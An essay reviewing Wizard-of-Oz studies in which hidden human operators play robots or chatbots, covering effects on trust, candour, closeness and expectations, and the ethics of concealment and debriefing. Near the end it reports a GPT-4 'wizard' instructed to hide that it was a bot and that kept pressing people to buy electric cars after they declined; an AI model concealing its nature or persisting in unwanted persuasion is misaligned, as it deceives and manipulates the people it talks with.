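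That earlier experiment tested a different kind of honesty, about the robot's limits. While 144 children aged 8 and 9 played with Nao for about 12 minutes, an experimenter interrupted 14 times. Half of the children heard about what the robot lacked. After it told a story, for example, the experimenter explained that someone had put the story into its computer beforehand. The other half heard remarks unrelated to the robot, such as one about the creatures in fairy tales. Children who heard about the robot's limits trusted it less but felt just as close to it.

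Trust therefore fell when children heard that the robot had no mind of its own, but not when they knew that a person was operating it, possibly because a known operator gives the child someone to trust. But the two experiments also differed in how often they reminded children, and 14 interruptions may have more effect than any single disclosure. Closeness did not fall in either experiment. MIT Media Lab's *making new robot friends* describes an incident in which researchers showed a group of children how a person controlled a robot and let them trigger its facial expressions. One boy then asked to teach the robot to make a paper airplane. When a researcher asked whether he wanted to teach the researcher instead, he said no, he wanted to teach the robot.

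Tozadore, Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Wizard of Oz vs autonomous*, had one group of children meet a robot with a hidden operator and another group meet an autonomous one, according to Nasir and colleagues' summary. The researchers then told the first group about the operator and had them rate the robot again. The children rated it less intelligent than before. This resembles what happens when the press exposes a product's hidden workers, because the children had to revise an opinion they had already formed. Some of them may have lowered their ratings because an adult had just told them about the operator and repeated the questions. But the drop is consistent with their having credited the robot with its operator's intelligence.

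Other experiments let children see a person working the robot from the start. In *You made him be alive*, Cameron, Fernando and colleagues (2017) showed 72 children a humanoid robot that stayed still, made faces when an experimenter pressed a button on its chest, or made the same faces by covert remote control. The children rated the robot on a scale from machine-like (negative) to person-like (positive). Those aged six and under gave an average of 0.24 under covert control and −0.70 when they saw the button pressed. Older children gave −0.17 and −0.43, but the difference was not significant. That seems at odds with *The wizard and I*, where children of 7 to 10 found a robot with a known operator less human-like. But Cameron and colleagues had only about 12 older children in each condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

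Visible control can also affect how children think a robot should be treated. Chernyak and Gary (2014), in *Autonomous Movement Predicts Children's Moral Regard and Prosocial Behavior*, linked a robot dog's autonomous movement to children's moral concern for it and kindness towards it. In *Children's psychological and moral attributions to a humanoid robot*, children were more likely to attribute psychological properties to a robot when it seemed to move by itself than when someone appeared to steer it with an attached device. A robot with a hidden operator also seems to move by itself.

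Knowing about an operator can make a robot seem more human. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, participants who were told that a person was controlling a robot remotely rated it as more human-like, friendly, sensitive and caring than participants who were told it was autonomous. The study's explanation is that they were describing the operator rather than the robot. A user who learns that her assistant has an operator might likewise think less of the software but feel more warmly toward the service.

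### From robots to assistants

Most of this evidence comes from people, many of them children, who met a robot once, often for a few minutes. Someone who has used an assistant every day for a year has far more experience to reinterpret when she learns about its operators. The children who felt as close to Nao as ever had known it only briefly, so their reactions are weak evidence of how a user would feel after confiding in a companion app for months.

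A robot's body may also make its operator easier to forget. *Interacting with a Human or a Humanoid Robot?* (Yamaoka, Kanda and colleagues, 2007) found that two thirds of participants felt they were interacting with the robot itself, and that their enjoyment did not depend on whether they had heard that a person controlled it. The researchers expected that knowledge to matter more in exchanges that used only language, with no body to hold people's attention. If they are right, experiments with robots underestimate how much disclosure would change people's feelings about a chatbot.

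The timing of disclosure also needs testing. *Transparency, teleoperation, and children's understanding of social robots* (Kory Westlund and Breazeal, 2016) proposed telling some children about the operator before they met a robot and others afterwards, then comparing the two groups' trust, emotions and learning. A similar experiment with adults and an assistant could separate the effect of knowing about an operator from the effect of finding out late.

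### The missing experiment on carry-over

None of these experiments tests whether expectations formed with a hidden operator carry over to a later automated system. This is the central gap in the evidence, because the main worry about hidden operators is that people will expect too much of software that has to work alone. Thomason and Litman's students each used only one version of the tutor. Nasir and colleagues tracked how far people followed advice after a defeat, but the robot and its operator stayed the same. The children in Tozadore and colleagues' study rated the same robot twice, so their ratings could show whether they changed their minds about that robot, but not what they expected of the next one.

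The physics tutor would suit such an experiment well, since it already exists in both versions. The researchers could have one group of students work through several problems with the human marker, then switch them to the software without telling them. Another group would use the software throughout. Just before the switch, and again after each later problem, every student would predict how many of the next 20 answers the tutor would mark correctly. Besides collecting these predictions, the researchers would record whether students answered in sentences or single words, which would show how they treated the tutor.

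If the human marker's influence carries over, the students who had that marker should start the second stage with higher predictions and fuller answers than the others. The gap should then close as the software rejects good answers. The number of problems this takes would measure how long an operator's influence lasts. Thomason and Litman expected confidence in their automated tutor to fall gradually, so the first few problems after the switch would matter most.

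Two more groups would make the experiment more useful. One would move from the human marker to software with a different name, voice and screen design, to test whether expectations carry over between products. The other would learn about the human marker just before the switch. If their predictions fell to the level of students who had used only the software, disclosure would have corrected the mistake. If they fell further, disclosure would have led students to underestimate the software.

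By van Straten and colleagues' calculation, each pair of groups would need about 128 people, so four groups would need about 256, more than five times the 46 students in the original study. However, the marker's job is simple and the sessions need no robot.

The result could also be that hidden operators lower trust in the software instead of inflating it. Students used to a nearly perfect marker might lose patience when the software rejects a good answer, and end up trusting it less than students who never had a better marker.

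## Experiments that change only what people are told

A user who confides in an assistant may be responding to its replies or to her belief about where they come from. Some researchers separate these influences by giving everyone the same replies and changing only what they say about the source. If people who are told "this is an AI" then behave differently from people who are told "this is a person", the difference must come from what they were told.

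The replies must be the same whatever participants are told. In a live conversation, someone who thinks she is talking to a machine may phrase her messages differently and so get different answers. Researchers can limit this by preparing the replies in advance, or by using operators who don't know what the participant was told.

### Help from an AI that does not exist

In the simplest of these experiments, researchers tell people that an AI is helping them with a task when it does nothing, like a sugar pill in a medical trial. The researchers then see what people expect and how well they do.

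Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble words online. In one experiment, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles without assistance and another 40 while an AI supposedly watched their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. In fact, the puzzles came in random order throughout. People expected to solve about three more puzzles with the AI, but they solved about 24 either way. Afterwards, they still rated their performance with the AI higher than without it, and that gap had not detectably narrowed.

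In the other experiment, 255 people read about three arrangements and then learned which one they would have. One group was told that an AI would use the webcam, another that the software would respond to their errors, and the third that they would get no help. Only the description of the error-based system raised expectations significantly, and the increase was modest. But people were also more likely to notice the kind of help they had been told to expect. The webcam group was the most likely to think that the puzzles had responded to their stress, and the error group to think that the puzzles had responded to their performance.

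The webcam story may have worked better in the experiment with 75 people because each person did the puzzles both with and without the supposed AI. Doing both draws attention to the AI's supposed benefits. It also makes it easier for participants to guess what answer the researchers want, which is a weakness of any study that promises people help and then asks whether they expect to do better.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, tried to lower expectations instead. They analysed results from 64 people, who saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and then chose which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it had been. In half of the trials, an AI was supposedly adapting the pace to their stress, measured through electrodes on their fingers. Some participants read that the system had improved earlier users' performance and was reliable. Others read that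 it had worsened earlier users' performance, raised their stress and was risky to use. Both groups expected to do better with the AI switched on, and the researchers detected no difference between them.

A follow-up with 90 people online suggests that some readers had not taken in the warning. Everyone read the negative description, but 46 people had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. These 46 expected about 3 more correct answers with the AI than without it, which was not distinguishable from no difference, while the others expected about 20 more. But the 46 still expected to be faster with the AI and to do slightly better overall, so a line in an app's terms of service is unlikely to change users' expectations much.

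In the laboratory study, however, only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI. Another 27 had some suspicions and 10 did not believe in it at all, so some of the optimism may have been politeness.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, chose a device that people know well, the computer mouse. They had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse, with one that machine learning supposedly steadied, and with one that supposedly also used signals from a sensor on the other hand. It was the same mouse each time. To make the story convincing, the researchers staged a small error while "connecting" to the AI. No participant suspected the deception, even when asked about it directly.

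The study measured performance with Fitts' law, a standard model of pointing that defines the difficulty of a click as log₂(2*D*/*W*), where *D* is the distance to the target and *W* is the target's width. Smaller or more distant targets therefore count as harder. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives throughput in bits per second. The researchers also adjusted *W* based on how much each person's clicks scattered, so throughput reflects accuracy as well as speed.

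| Study | What it measured | Without AI | With supposed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues | Puzzles people expected to solve, out of 40 | 21.1 | 24.4 |
| | Puzzles they solved | 24.3 | 24.5 |
| Kloft and colleagues | Letters people thought they would get or had got right, out of 200 | 130 | 142 |
| | Letters they got right, per 200 | 179 | 180 |
| von Felten and colleagues | Expected performance, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 5.6 for both versions |
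| | Throughput, in bits per second | 5.54 | 5.57 and 5.60 |

In all three studies, the supposed AI raised expectations far more than it raised performance. Two of the studies found no reliable gain in performance, and Kloft and colleagues found a tiny one. With the supposed AI, their participants responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and were right 0.7 percentage points more often. Kloft and colleagues analysed these results with a model in which a person gathers evidence until she has enough to choose. With the AI supposedly on, people gathered evidence faster and waited for slightly more of it, so the belief may have changed how they approached the task.

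In both studies that asked people to predict a score, they underestimated how well they would do without help. Promising them an AI brought their predictions closer to their actual scores, and in the puzzle study the two almost matched. Their expectations were inflated about the AI's contribution, because they gave it credit for answers they would have got right anyway.

The three studies agree less about what happens after people have used the system. Kosch and colleagues found that people still believed they had done better with the AI. Von Felten and colleagues found no significant difference in how usable or demanding people found the mouse, and if anything the version with the sensor seemed less usable. But they did not repeat their question about performance relative to the other versions. In interviews, many students described the supposedly steadied mouse as smoother or faster, and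 one liked not having to make such large hand movements. The belief may well have survived in a form the questionnaires did not detect.

A user whose assistant has a hidden operator has much better grounds for this belief, because she really is getting help. The participants in these studies got no help, and many still found signs of it. But people who believe software is good don't necessarily rely on it more. Von Felten and colleagues cite a study by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling a statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how closely they followed its advice.

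### Promising less than the operator delivers

A company also chooses what kind of AI it claims to have. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this choice by hiring five customer-support professionals to secretly play a travel-booking chatbot. Participants asked it about flights and hotels for a holiday in New York, Berlin or Paris. The operators answered from a small database, often with prepared wording, and said so when the database did not have the answer.

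Before the chat, participants read that the bot was "modeled after" a particular kind of person. The researchers had chosen the descriptions by asking other people how warm and competent each sounded. A "trained professional travel assistant" sounded warm and competent, a "shrewd travel executive" competent but cold, a "toddler" warm but incompetent, and an "inexperienced teenager" neither. Some participants read no description. The operators did not know who had read what, and each new participant they chatted with was in a randomly chosen condition.

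The researchers analysed 140 people in this first study. They left out another 13 who had suspected a human operator, usually because of a typing error or a slow reply. They also asked 80 other people, who never used the bot, whether they would like to try it. All ratings below run from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Bot sounds incompetent | Bot sounds competent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
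| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to go on using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to help it and cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Interest in trying it, among people who never used it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

After using the bot, people who had expected little liked it more than people who had expected a lot. Khadpe and colleagues explain this with contrast theory, which holds that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected. Under the competing assimilation theory, people see what they expect to see, so they would have preferred the bots described as competent.

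The researchers describe users as less forgiving of a bot that sounds competent, but their figures seem to fit a milder reading. Usability ratings rose after the chat in both groups, so on average both bots did better than people had expected, though the competent-sounding bot exceeded expectations by less.

A further study compared five warm descriptions of a bot, each implying more competence than the last, with about 20 people per description. Willingness to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the "toddler", 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the "trained professional". A "middle schooler" did not differ significantly from any of the others on this measure. Most of the benefit therefore came from one extreme description. The idea of a toddler comparing flights to Berlin is funny as well as surprising, and the novelty might not last beyond the 15 to 20 minutes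 that people spent with the bot.

Describing the bot as warm had a different effect, making people more willing to cooperate with it. They also wrote more to it (101 words on average, against 82) and spent about four minutes longer with it. The operators had instructions to keep their replies emotionally neutral, so the extra conversation seems to have come from the description. Calling a companion app caring could therefore lead users to say more, even before anyone behind it writes a kind reply.

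These results seem to conflict with the sham-AI studies, where high expectations survived and nobody was let down. The difference may be due to how easily people could tell whether the AI had helped. Someone unscrambling words can't tell whether an AI made the last puzzle easier, so she can go on believing it did, whereas someone booking a trip can see whether the bot found her a hotel. Kosch and colleagues cite a video game experiment by Michalco and colleagues that fits this explanation. Good reviews made people rate a game higher if they enjoyed it, but lower if they didn't.

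A company with hidden operators would be best received if it described its assistant modestly and provided excellent service. It could call the assistant an early version that is still learning, attract enough curious people to try it, and have contractors exceed their expectations. The modest description would not stop those users from overestimating the software.

Contrast should then work against the company when the operators leave. By then, the user's expectations come from months of good service, not the description. If contrast theory is right, she will judge the unaided software more harshly than a new customer would, even if both get the same answers. This is one reason to think that, in the experiment proposed earlier, students who switched from a human marker to software would lose patience rather than trust the software too much.

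### Whether anyone is listening

People judge an assistant partly by what they expect of it, but what they tell it depends more on who they think will hear. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) studied this with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who asked people about their lives and mental health. She began with easy questions, such as where they were from, then asked about symptoms, such as how well they slept, and ended by asking what they were most proud of.

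The experiment varied both who controlled the interviewer and what the researchers told participants about her. For some participants, software ran the interviewer, and for others, people in another room chose her questions and sympathetic responses from a fixed set. Separately, the researchers told participants either that she was fully automated or that she was "like a puppet" and that a colleague would see and hear them. In one of the four combinations, people controlled the interviewer but participants were told she was automated, which is the situation of a user with a hidden operator.

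Of 239 recruits, 154 remained in the analysis. People who thought that the interviewer was automated were less afraid that she would judge them (an average score of 16.5 against 18.6). They also scored lower on a questionnaire that measures how favorably people present themselves (56.3 against 59.8). The paper reports the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.4. The difference in self-presentation was similar, at 0.37. Both effects are moderate, and the second only just reached statistical significance.

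The real operator had no detectable effect on either measure, so participants with a hidden operator were apparently as much at ease as those whom only software could hear. People rated the interviewer's usability higher with an operator (73.9) than without one (67.2), probably because the software made more mistakes. A company therefore has two reasons to hide its operators. Users are less guarded when told they are talking to a machine, and the human work makes the product better.

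Participants' comments fit the scores. One who believed they were talking to software said, "A human being would be judgmental. I shared a lot of personal things". Another, who had been told about the people in the next room, complained of not even knowing them and reported holding things back.

The study has several limitations. It measured how people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. Most of the excluded recruits gave the wrong answer when asked who had controlled the interviewer, and leaving out people who did not believe a label can exaggerate its effect. The label also did more than name a source, since participants in the human condition heard that someone would be watching them live. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Dr. Gale Lucas's Human-AI Interaction Research Featured in Fast Company* summarises a journal article by Lucas and colleagues, also from 2014,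 that found the same pattern of results. The article appears to describe the same experiment, so it does not count as a replication.

Being watched live may matter most. Gratch and colleagues cite a survey technique in which people write their answers on paper and seal them in an envelope, so that the interviewer doesn't see them. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will eventually read their answers. By the same logic, a user could speak freely knowing that staff may review chats for quality, but hold back if she knew that a person was reading each message as it arrived.

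In Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, Ho describes a related experiment with Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner, published in 2018. Everyone chatted with a person, but the researchers told some participants that their partner was a chatbot. Participants talked either about their feelings on something that worried them or only about their schedule for the day. Talking about feelings helped more than talking about facts. According to *Replika in the Metaverse*, which reviews the study, there were 98 participants, and those who thought they had confided in a chatbot gained as much emotionally and psychologically as those who knew they had confided in a person.

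All of the participants who were told they were talking to a chatbot had a hidden operator, so the experiment provides unusually direct evidence. It suggests that a user can get real comfort from an operator she doesn't know about. But with about 49 people under each label, the experiment would probably have missed any difference smaller than roughly half a standard deviation. The effects Gratch and colleagues found were smaller than that, so the label could have had some effect that the experiment didn't detect.

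*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports a small experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues that seems to point the other way. Twenty-two adults talked to the same scripted chatbot twice, once as "Chatbot D12" and once as "Sam", a human research assistant. They wrote more to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that both were chatbots. But they expressed stronger emotions to D12 and rated it as slightly friendlier.

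People can write more without being more candid. The questions were about work, health, social life and goals, which people can discuss at length without embarrassing themselves, and they may give a person fuller answers than a machine out of politeness. Fear of judgement matters more when the truth is shameful, and on such subjects people who are told they are talking to a machine could still reveal things they would keep from Sam. The answers to D12 were shorter but expressed stronger emotions, which is compatible with this, though 22 people are too few to settle it.

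The advantage of a machine label may also fade. Gratch and colleagues mention research by Vardoulakis in which patients became more concerned with making a good impression the longer they used a virtual human, and less so with a text-based system. If this holds generally, users of a companion app with a face and a voice could gradually lose the candour that its machine label encouraged, while users of a plain chat window would not.

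### Whether anyone cares

Telling people that their conversation partner is human seems to help them feel closer to it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people across two studies did a text version of the "Fast Friends Procedure", an exercise for building a relationship quickly. Other people or a large language model had written all of the partner's replies beforehand. Neither the participants nor the researchers running the sessions knew which replies came from humans.

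In the more personal conversations, participants felt closer to the AI than to the human partners, but only when they were told the AI was human. Kleinert and colleagues attribute this to the AI's replies, which disclosed more about "itself" than the people disclosed about themselves. Software can thus write replies that make people feel closer to it, but the effect seems weaker when people know that software wrote them.

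*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a 2025 review, offers a possible reason, drawing on a model in which closeness grows when someone reveals something personal and the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for. A well-written reply can show understanding whether a person or a machine wrote it, but it is harder to feel that a machine cares. The same reply may therefore create less closeness when the reader believes a machine wrote it.

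People can therefore find it easier to admit something shameful when they think they are talking to a machine, but the reply can mean more to them if they think a person wrote it. When the operator is hidden, the user gets only the first advantage. The operator may really sympathise with her, but she discounts the sympathy because she thinks software produced it. How much she loses is uncertain, since Ho and colleagues found no such loss in live conversations, while Kleinert and colleagues found that the label mattered for replies prepared in advance.

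### Learning afterwards that a person was there

Suppose a user spends months telling a companion app about her failing marriage, then learns that a contractor read her messages and wrote many of the replies. None of these experiments shows how she would react. Gratch et al. and Khadpe et al. told participants the truth only after the last questionnaire, so the participants' ratings can't reflect it. Any prediction about her is inferred from how people behave when they believe one label or the other from the start.

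If the machine label made a user more candid by keeping her from worrying about being judged, she will probably start to worry about what she has already said when she learns that a human contractor was listening. Had she known from the beginning, she could have chosen what to leave out. She will probably regret her most embarrassing disclosures most and become more guarded with other assistants, including those that have no human operators.

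Her feelings about the replies are harder to predict. If the same words feel more intimate when people are told a human wrote them, she might look back on the replies more fondly and be moved that a person stayed with her through a bad night. An experiment that revealed a real operator gives this some support, since people rated a robot as more caring when they heard that a person controlled it. But unlike her, they had not confided in it for months under a false impression. Learning about the operator may convince her that someone understood her but also make her doubt that he cared, especially if he was paid to chat.

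Ho and colleagues' design could test much of this. After the conversation, researchers would tell everyone who thought they were talking to a chatbot that their partner had been a person, then measure distress and closeness again and offer to delete the transcript. If exposure causes the distress, people who had talked about their feelings should be more upset, and more likely to want the transcript deleted, than people who had only described their schedule. If deception causes it, the two groups should react about equally. Adding a third group, who knew about the person all along, would help researchers estimate how much of the distress comes from finding out late and how much from having confided in a stranger.

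## How researchers hide and disclose the operator in Wizard-of-Oz studies

Researchers work hard to hide the wizard, because they learn little about how people treat machines if participants notice a human operator. Some of their methods affect what participants come to believe about AI.

### Making the wizard believable

Sounds and timing can give a wizard away, because people can link a robot's movements to the clicks of a keyboard and mouse. Shrestha, Fermuller and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior*, had people use speech and gestures to tell a robot to do things like cut onions, while a researcher secretly controlled it. The researchers masked the real clicks with random ones, but pilot participants still worked out that someone might be controlling the robot. No participant suspected a wizard after the researchers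 built a silent rubber remote control that they could use from a pocket while walking around or staring at a phone.

In Porcheron and colleagues' study of a robot vacuum cleaner, the wizard sat in the same room with a laptop, supposedly observing. A second researcher stood with the participant and read out instructions from a script, so the wizard also knew what was coming next. In one scenario, the wizard set the robot cleaning and the second researcher asked the participant to interrupt it. The wizard had to listen for the command, stop the robot and pick a spoken reply. If the participant told the robot to go to another area, the wizard had to return it to its base before sending it there. The script could not cover everything, because the study was meant to find out what people would say. When the equipment failed, the two researchers had to fix it without revealing what the wizard was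 doing.

*Vero* (Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues, 2023) hid its wizards in video calls. Small teams worked on puzzles with a supposed AI teammate called "Vero", played by 23 different people. The operators taped over their cameras and displayed an animated shape that bounced, waved or jumped when they wanted to speak. They used their own voices because computer voices had made conversations slow and unnatural in early tests. To make a human-sounding AI plausible, an introductory video showed Google's Duplex software booking a haircut by phone. The video also described Vero as having many accents and being "highly classified", which explained why its voice varied and why nobody had heard of it.

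Vero's operators worked from a script, with lines such as "That is not in my database" for questions it didn't cover. Khadpe and colleagues trained their travel-booking operators in practice conversations and gave them templates for common exchanges. Scripts keep different operators consistent and help hide the wizard, two challenges each named by 7 of the 20 people Schlögl and colleagues interviewed. Participants who took Vero for an AI often mentioned its generic answers and limited knowledge.

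An operator's delays are harder to hide. Eberhart, Bansal and McMillan (2021), in *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues*, gave 30 programmers a text assistant called Apiza to help them use unfamiliar code libraries. The wizards searched the documentation with a special tool and pasted in passages, so they sent about six times as many words as the programmers typed. The programmers still rated Apiza's pace at only about 2.8 out of 5, while they rated how well it understood them at about 4. Because a person was answering, they could have come away thinking that AI was both cleverer and slower than it was.

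One of Schlögl and colleagues' 20 interviewees suggested giving the wizard a single well-defined task and letting software add the delays and errors, which would make the simulation more realistic and leave the wizard with less to do. Only two of the interviewees mentioned simulating errors. Researchers can also divide the wizard's work among more than one person. In *Wizundry*, Hu, Yen and colleagues ask whether a single wizard is still enough now that people expect more of AI, and present a platform on which several wizards simulate a speech interface together.

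### Scripted speech, human understanding

Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction from 2001 to 2011. Riek found that researchers limited what the wizard could make the robot say or do in 90.7 percent of the experiments, but limited what the wizard could recognise in only 11 percent.

A robot with twenty stock phrases sounds like a machine, but a wizard who hears participants normally can still understand mumbling, slang and half-finished sentences. A participant who sees the robot pick the right phrase every time has good reason to think that robots understand speech very well. To prevent this, researchers have to limit the wizard's understanding as well as the robot's phrases. In the study by Good and colleagues, the operator let error messages through when a command was too complicated for a program to parse.

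Only 3.7 percent of the studies reported measuring the wizard's mistakes, and 5.4 percent reported training the wizard. Without an error rate, nobody can say how good the simulated system was, or how far participants' impressions of it were from what real software could do. Riek proposed guidelines to improve reporting.

Rosén, Billing and colleagues wrote in *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) that there was still no standard way to handle the ethics of Wizard-of-Oz studies. They also cited earlier work showing that researchers in the field underreport their ethical conduct, which would include whether and how they debriefed participants.

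### How many participants notice

Khadpe and colleagues report that 10.4 percent of participants suspected a human, which is 13 of the 125 people they had planned to recruit. Besides those 13, 140 people remained in the analysis, so the true rate was 13 of 153, or 8.5 percent. In the Vero study, 14 of 168 participants, or 8.3 percent, thought they had worked with a human.

Hohenstein, Larson and colleagues report the same rate in an earlier paper, also called *Vero*, but it covers the same 168 people, so it is not a second result. They also report that 8 of the 61 participants most comfortable with new technology (13 percent) thought Vero was human, compared with 6 of the other 105 (6 percent). With only 14 such people in total, the difference could easily be chance.

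Both studies probably missed some participants' doubts. Khadpe and colleagues asked participants how they thought the system worked technically, and counted those who brought up a human. Someone with a mild suspicion could have answered without mentioning it. Schecter and colleagues asked whether Vero was most likely "a technology", "a human" or something else, so a participant who thought there was a 40 percent chance of a human would have chosen "a technology". When Kloft and colleagues asked participants how much they had believed in a sham AI, fewer than half said they had fully believed in it.

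Some participants who believed the bot was automated were very sure of it. One of them, a programmer in Khadpe and colleagues' study, explained that the bot parsed words from a fixed vocabulary and checked them against a database. There was a database, but a person was searching it. The programmer's technical knowledge had helped them build a detailed but mistaken account of how the software worked.

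Khadpe and colleagues excluded participants who suspected a human operator. This is sensible when researchers want to know how people behave towards something they take for a machine, but it limits the sample to people who believed the deception. A company's customers also include people who suspect an operator, and they may behave differently.

The size of the problem depends on how many people the researchers exclude. Suppose a belief has an effect *e* on people who hold it and no effect on anyone else. If a share *p* of participants don't hold it, the average effect across all participants is *e*(1 − *p*). Excluding 8.5 percent of participants would then exaggerate the average effect only slightly. But Gratch and colleagues lost 85 of their 239 recruits, mostly because those recruits answered incorrectly when asked who controlled the virtual interviewer. If none of the 85 would have responded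 to the label, the effect on fear of judgement would fall from about 0.4 standard deviations to about 0.26 across all recruits.

Excluding participants who suspect a hidden operator can also distort comparisons between versions of a system. If one version has slower operators and arouses more suspicion, researchers will exclude more sceptical people from that group, and the remaining participants in the two groups will no longer be alike.

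### The case for telling participants, and the reply

Rosén and colleagues argue that participants in a Wizard-of-Oz study need to understand what the robot can really do, because the study will shape what they expect of robots in future. If later robots fall short, people may lose trust in them, so researchers may have a duty to be open about a robot's abilities. The argument depends on people carrying expectations from the study over to later robots, which no experiment described so far has tested with a hidden operator. But people do carry expectations from one task to another, so the worry is reasonable.

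The usual defense of concealment is that it is necessary and that debriefing repairs the harm. Eberhart and colleagues argue that it was necessary because they wanted conversations that could train a real assistant, and people talk differently to machines than to other people. In their transcripts, programmers often avoided pronouns, perhaps in case Apiza lost track of what "it" meant, and some typed search terms such as "Allegro play sound" instead of a question. They would probably have written more naturally to a colleague. But the researchers told all 30 programmers that Apiza was an "advanced AI", so the study can't show how much knowing about the human operator would have changed what they wrote.

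The need for concealment also varies with the purpose of the study. It is greatest when researchers are collecting language to train a system, because they need the wording itself. It is weaker when they want to know whether people would find a feature useful, because participants could often judge that even if they knew a person was simulating it.

Even when researchers must conceal the operator, they can choose how much false information to give participants. *The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) distinguishes leaving things out from telling participants falsehoods. A researcher who introduces a wizard as an observer and says nothing more has mainly left something out. The Vero video described a fictitious secret AI project, which gave participants more false beliefs to unlearn.

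Wording that is literally true can mislead as well. Collins discusses experiments by Logg and colleagues in which the "algorithm" advising participants was an average of other people's guesses. The researchers said that calling this average an algorithm let them avoid deception. Collins disagreed, because people who hear that an algorithm has estimated someone's attractiveness will imagine something more sophisticated than an average.

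### Whether debriefing corrects beliefs

After the Vero sessions, a researcher met each team, revealed the deception, answered questions and let people withdraw from the study. Khadpe and colleagues told participants they had been talking to a human. Eberhart and colleagues end their description of the sessions with an exit survey and do not mention a debriefing, though they may have held one.

None of the three papers reports asking participants afterwards what they believed about AI. The papers are evidence that researchers told participants the truth in two cases and may have in the third, but not that this changed anyone's expectations.

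Experiments that reveal a robot's operator come closer to testing this, but their results are mixed. The children in Tozadore and colleagues' study revised their opinion of the robot, while few of the adults in Nasir and colleagues' study ended up believing the robot's announcement. A researcher who answers participants' questions in person should be more convincing than one sentence from a robot, especially if she shows them the wizard's controls.

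A participant can also believe everything in a debriefing and still misjudge AI. Once she learns that Vero was a student with a covered camera, she knows that Vero doesn't exist, but she may still think that similar AI teammates do, since the video presented Duplex as a real product. Or she may decide that talking machines are generally fake. Telling her who was speaking doesn't show her whether either belief is true.

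To meet Rosén and colleagues' standard, researchers would also have to explain what real systems can do. This is easiest when the study includes working software. Good and colleagues, for example, could have told their first participants how few of their commands the email program recognised without help. When a wizard simulates the whole system, researchers have no such figure and would have to describe the nearest real system instead, including where it fails.

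A simple experiment could test whether debriefing corrects participants' beliefs about real assistants. Participants would predict how well a real assistant would do on ten tasks before the debriefing, straight afterwards and a month later. People who had never interacted with the wizard would make predictions about the same tasks. If debriefing works, the two groups' predictions should match straight afterwards and a month later. Researchers could also compare the usual debriefing, which only reveals the operator, with one that adds a demonstration of real software. If the predictions match only after the demonstration, revealing the operator is not enough.

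### What deceived participants take into the next study

Collins raises a different objection, that deception in one experiment can spoil others. Experimental economists effectively ban lying to participants, while psychologists allow it and debrief people afterwards. Collins finds that in research on how people use computers, a study's "AI" is commonly a set of answers the researchers wrote. Participants who learn about such a deception may trust the next experimenter less and behave differently. Collins cites Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, in which people who suspected deception were less likely to go along with the group.

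Many researchers recruit from the same online platforms, so one team's deception can affect another team's results. Khadpe and colleagues recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small paid tasks and many of them take part in many studies. Their participants could go on to other experiments having just learned that a chatbot might be a person.

If Collins is right, the more convincing a debriefing is, the more reason participants have to doubt the next AI they meet, even if that one is real. Researchers who skipped debriefing would protect later experiments but leave participants with false beliefs. They can avoid both harms only by deceiving fewer people.

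Collins presents no new data, and the suspicion rates give the argument little support so far. The rate was about the same on Mechanical Turk, where people take part in many studies, as among Vero's participants, who were recruited around the researchers' universities. But the two teams asked different questions, and neither reported how many deceptive studies people had already been in. Researchers could easily test the argument by asking about this, since suspicion should rise with each earlier debriefing. They would also need to check whether people hide their suspicions, for instance because they fear they might lose their payment.

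### Language models as wizards

Collins also argues that large language models have weakened the technical excuse for faking an AI, because researchers can now easily give participants a real one. Some researchers use a model in place of the human wizard. Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-4 in *On LLM Wizards*. They first ran 131 conversations in which GPT-4 played both the wizard and the participant, to check for harmful messages without exposing anyone to them. The messages were not toxic, but the wizard repeated itself more as the conversations went on. The researchers then chose the settings that worked best and had 56 people chat with "Jamie", a GPT-4 wizard that tried to persuade them to switch to an electric car.

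A model can hold many conversations at once without getting tired, and it spares people an unpleasant job. Some of Vero's operators reported rude or sarcastic treatment, and one described a team as "pretty hostile". Jamie's conversations went well on the whole, and participants rated their rapport with it 4.4 out of 5. Slow replies can expose a human wizard, but many participants recognised Jamie as a bot because it typed too fast. It also kept pushing after people had said they didn't want an electric car, and it sometimes assumed they could charge one at home. GPT-4 is an old model, so newer ones may not share these faults.

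If researchers tell participants that they are talking to an AI and a language model writes the replies, the most important statement is true, and participants see software's strengths and mistakes instead of a person's. Fang and colleagues, however, told participants only that they would talk to "Jamie" and had the model hide that it was a bot. Anyone who took Jamie for a person made the opposite mistake from a user who takes a hidden operator for an AI.

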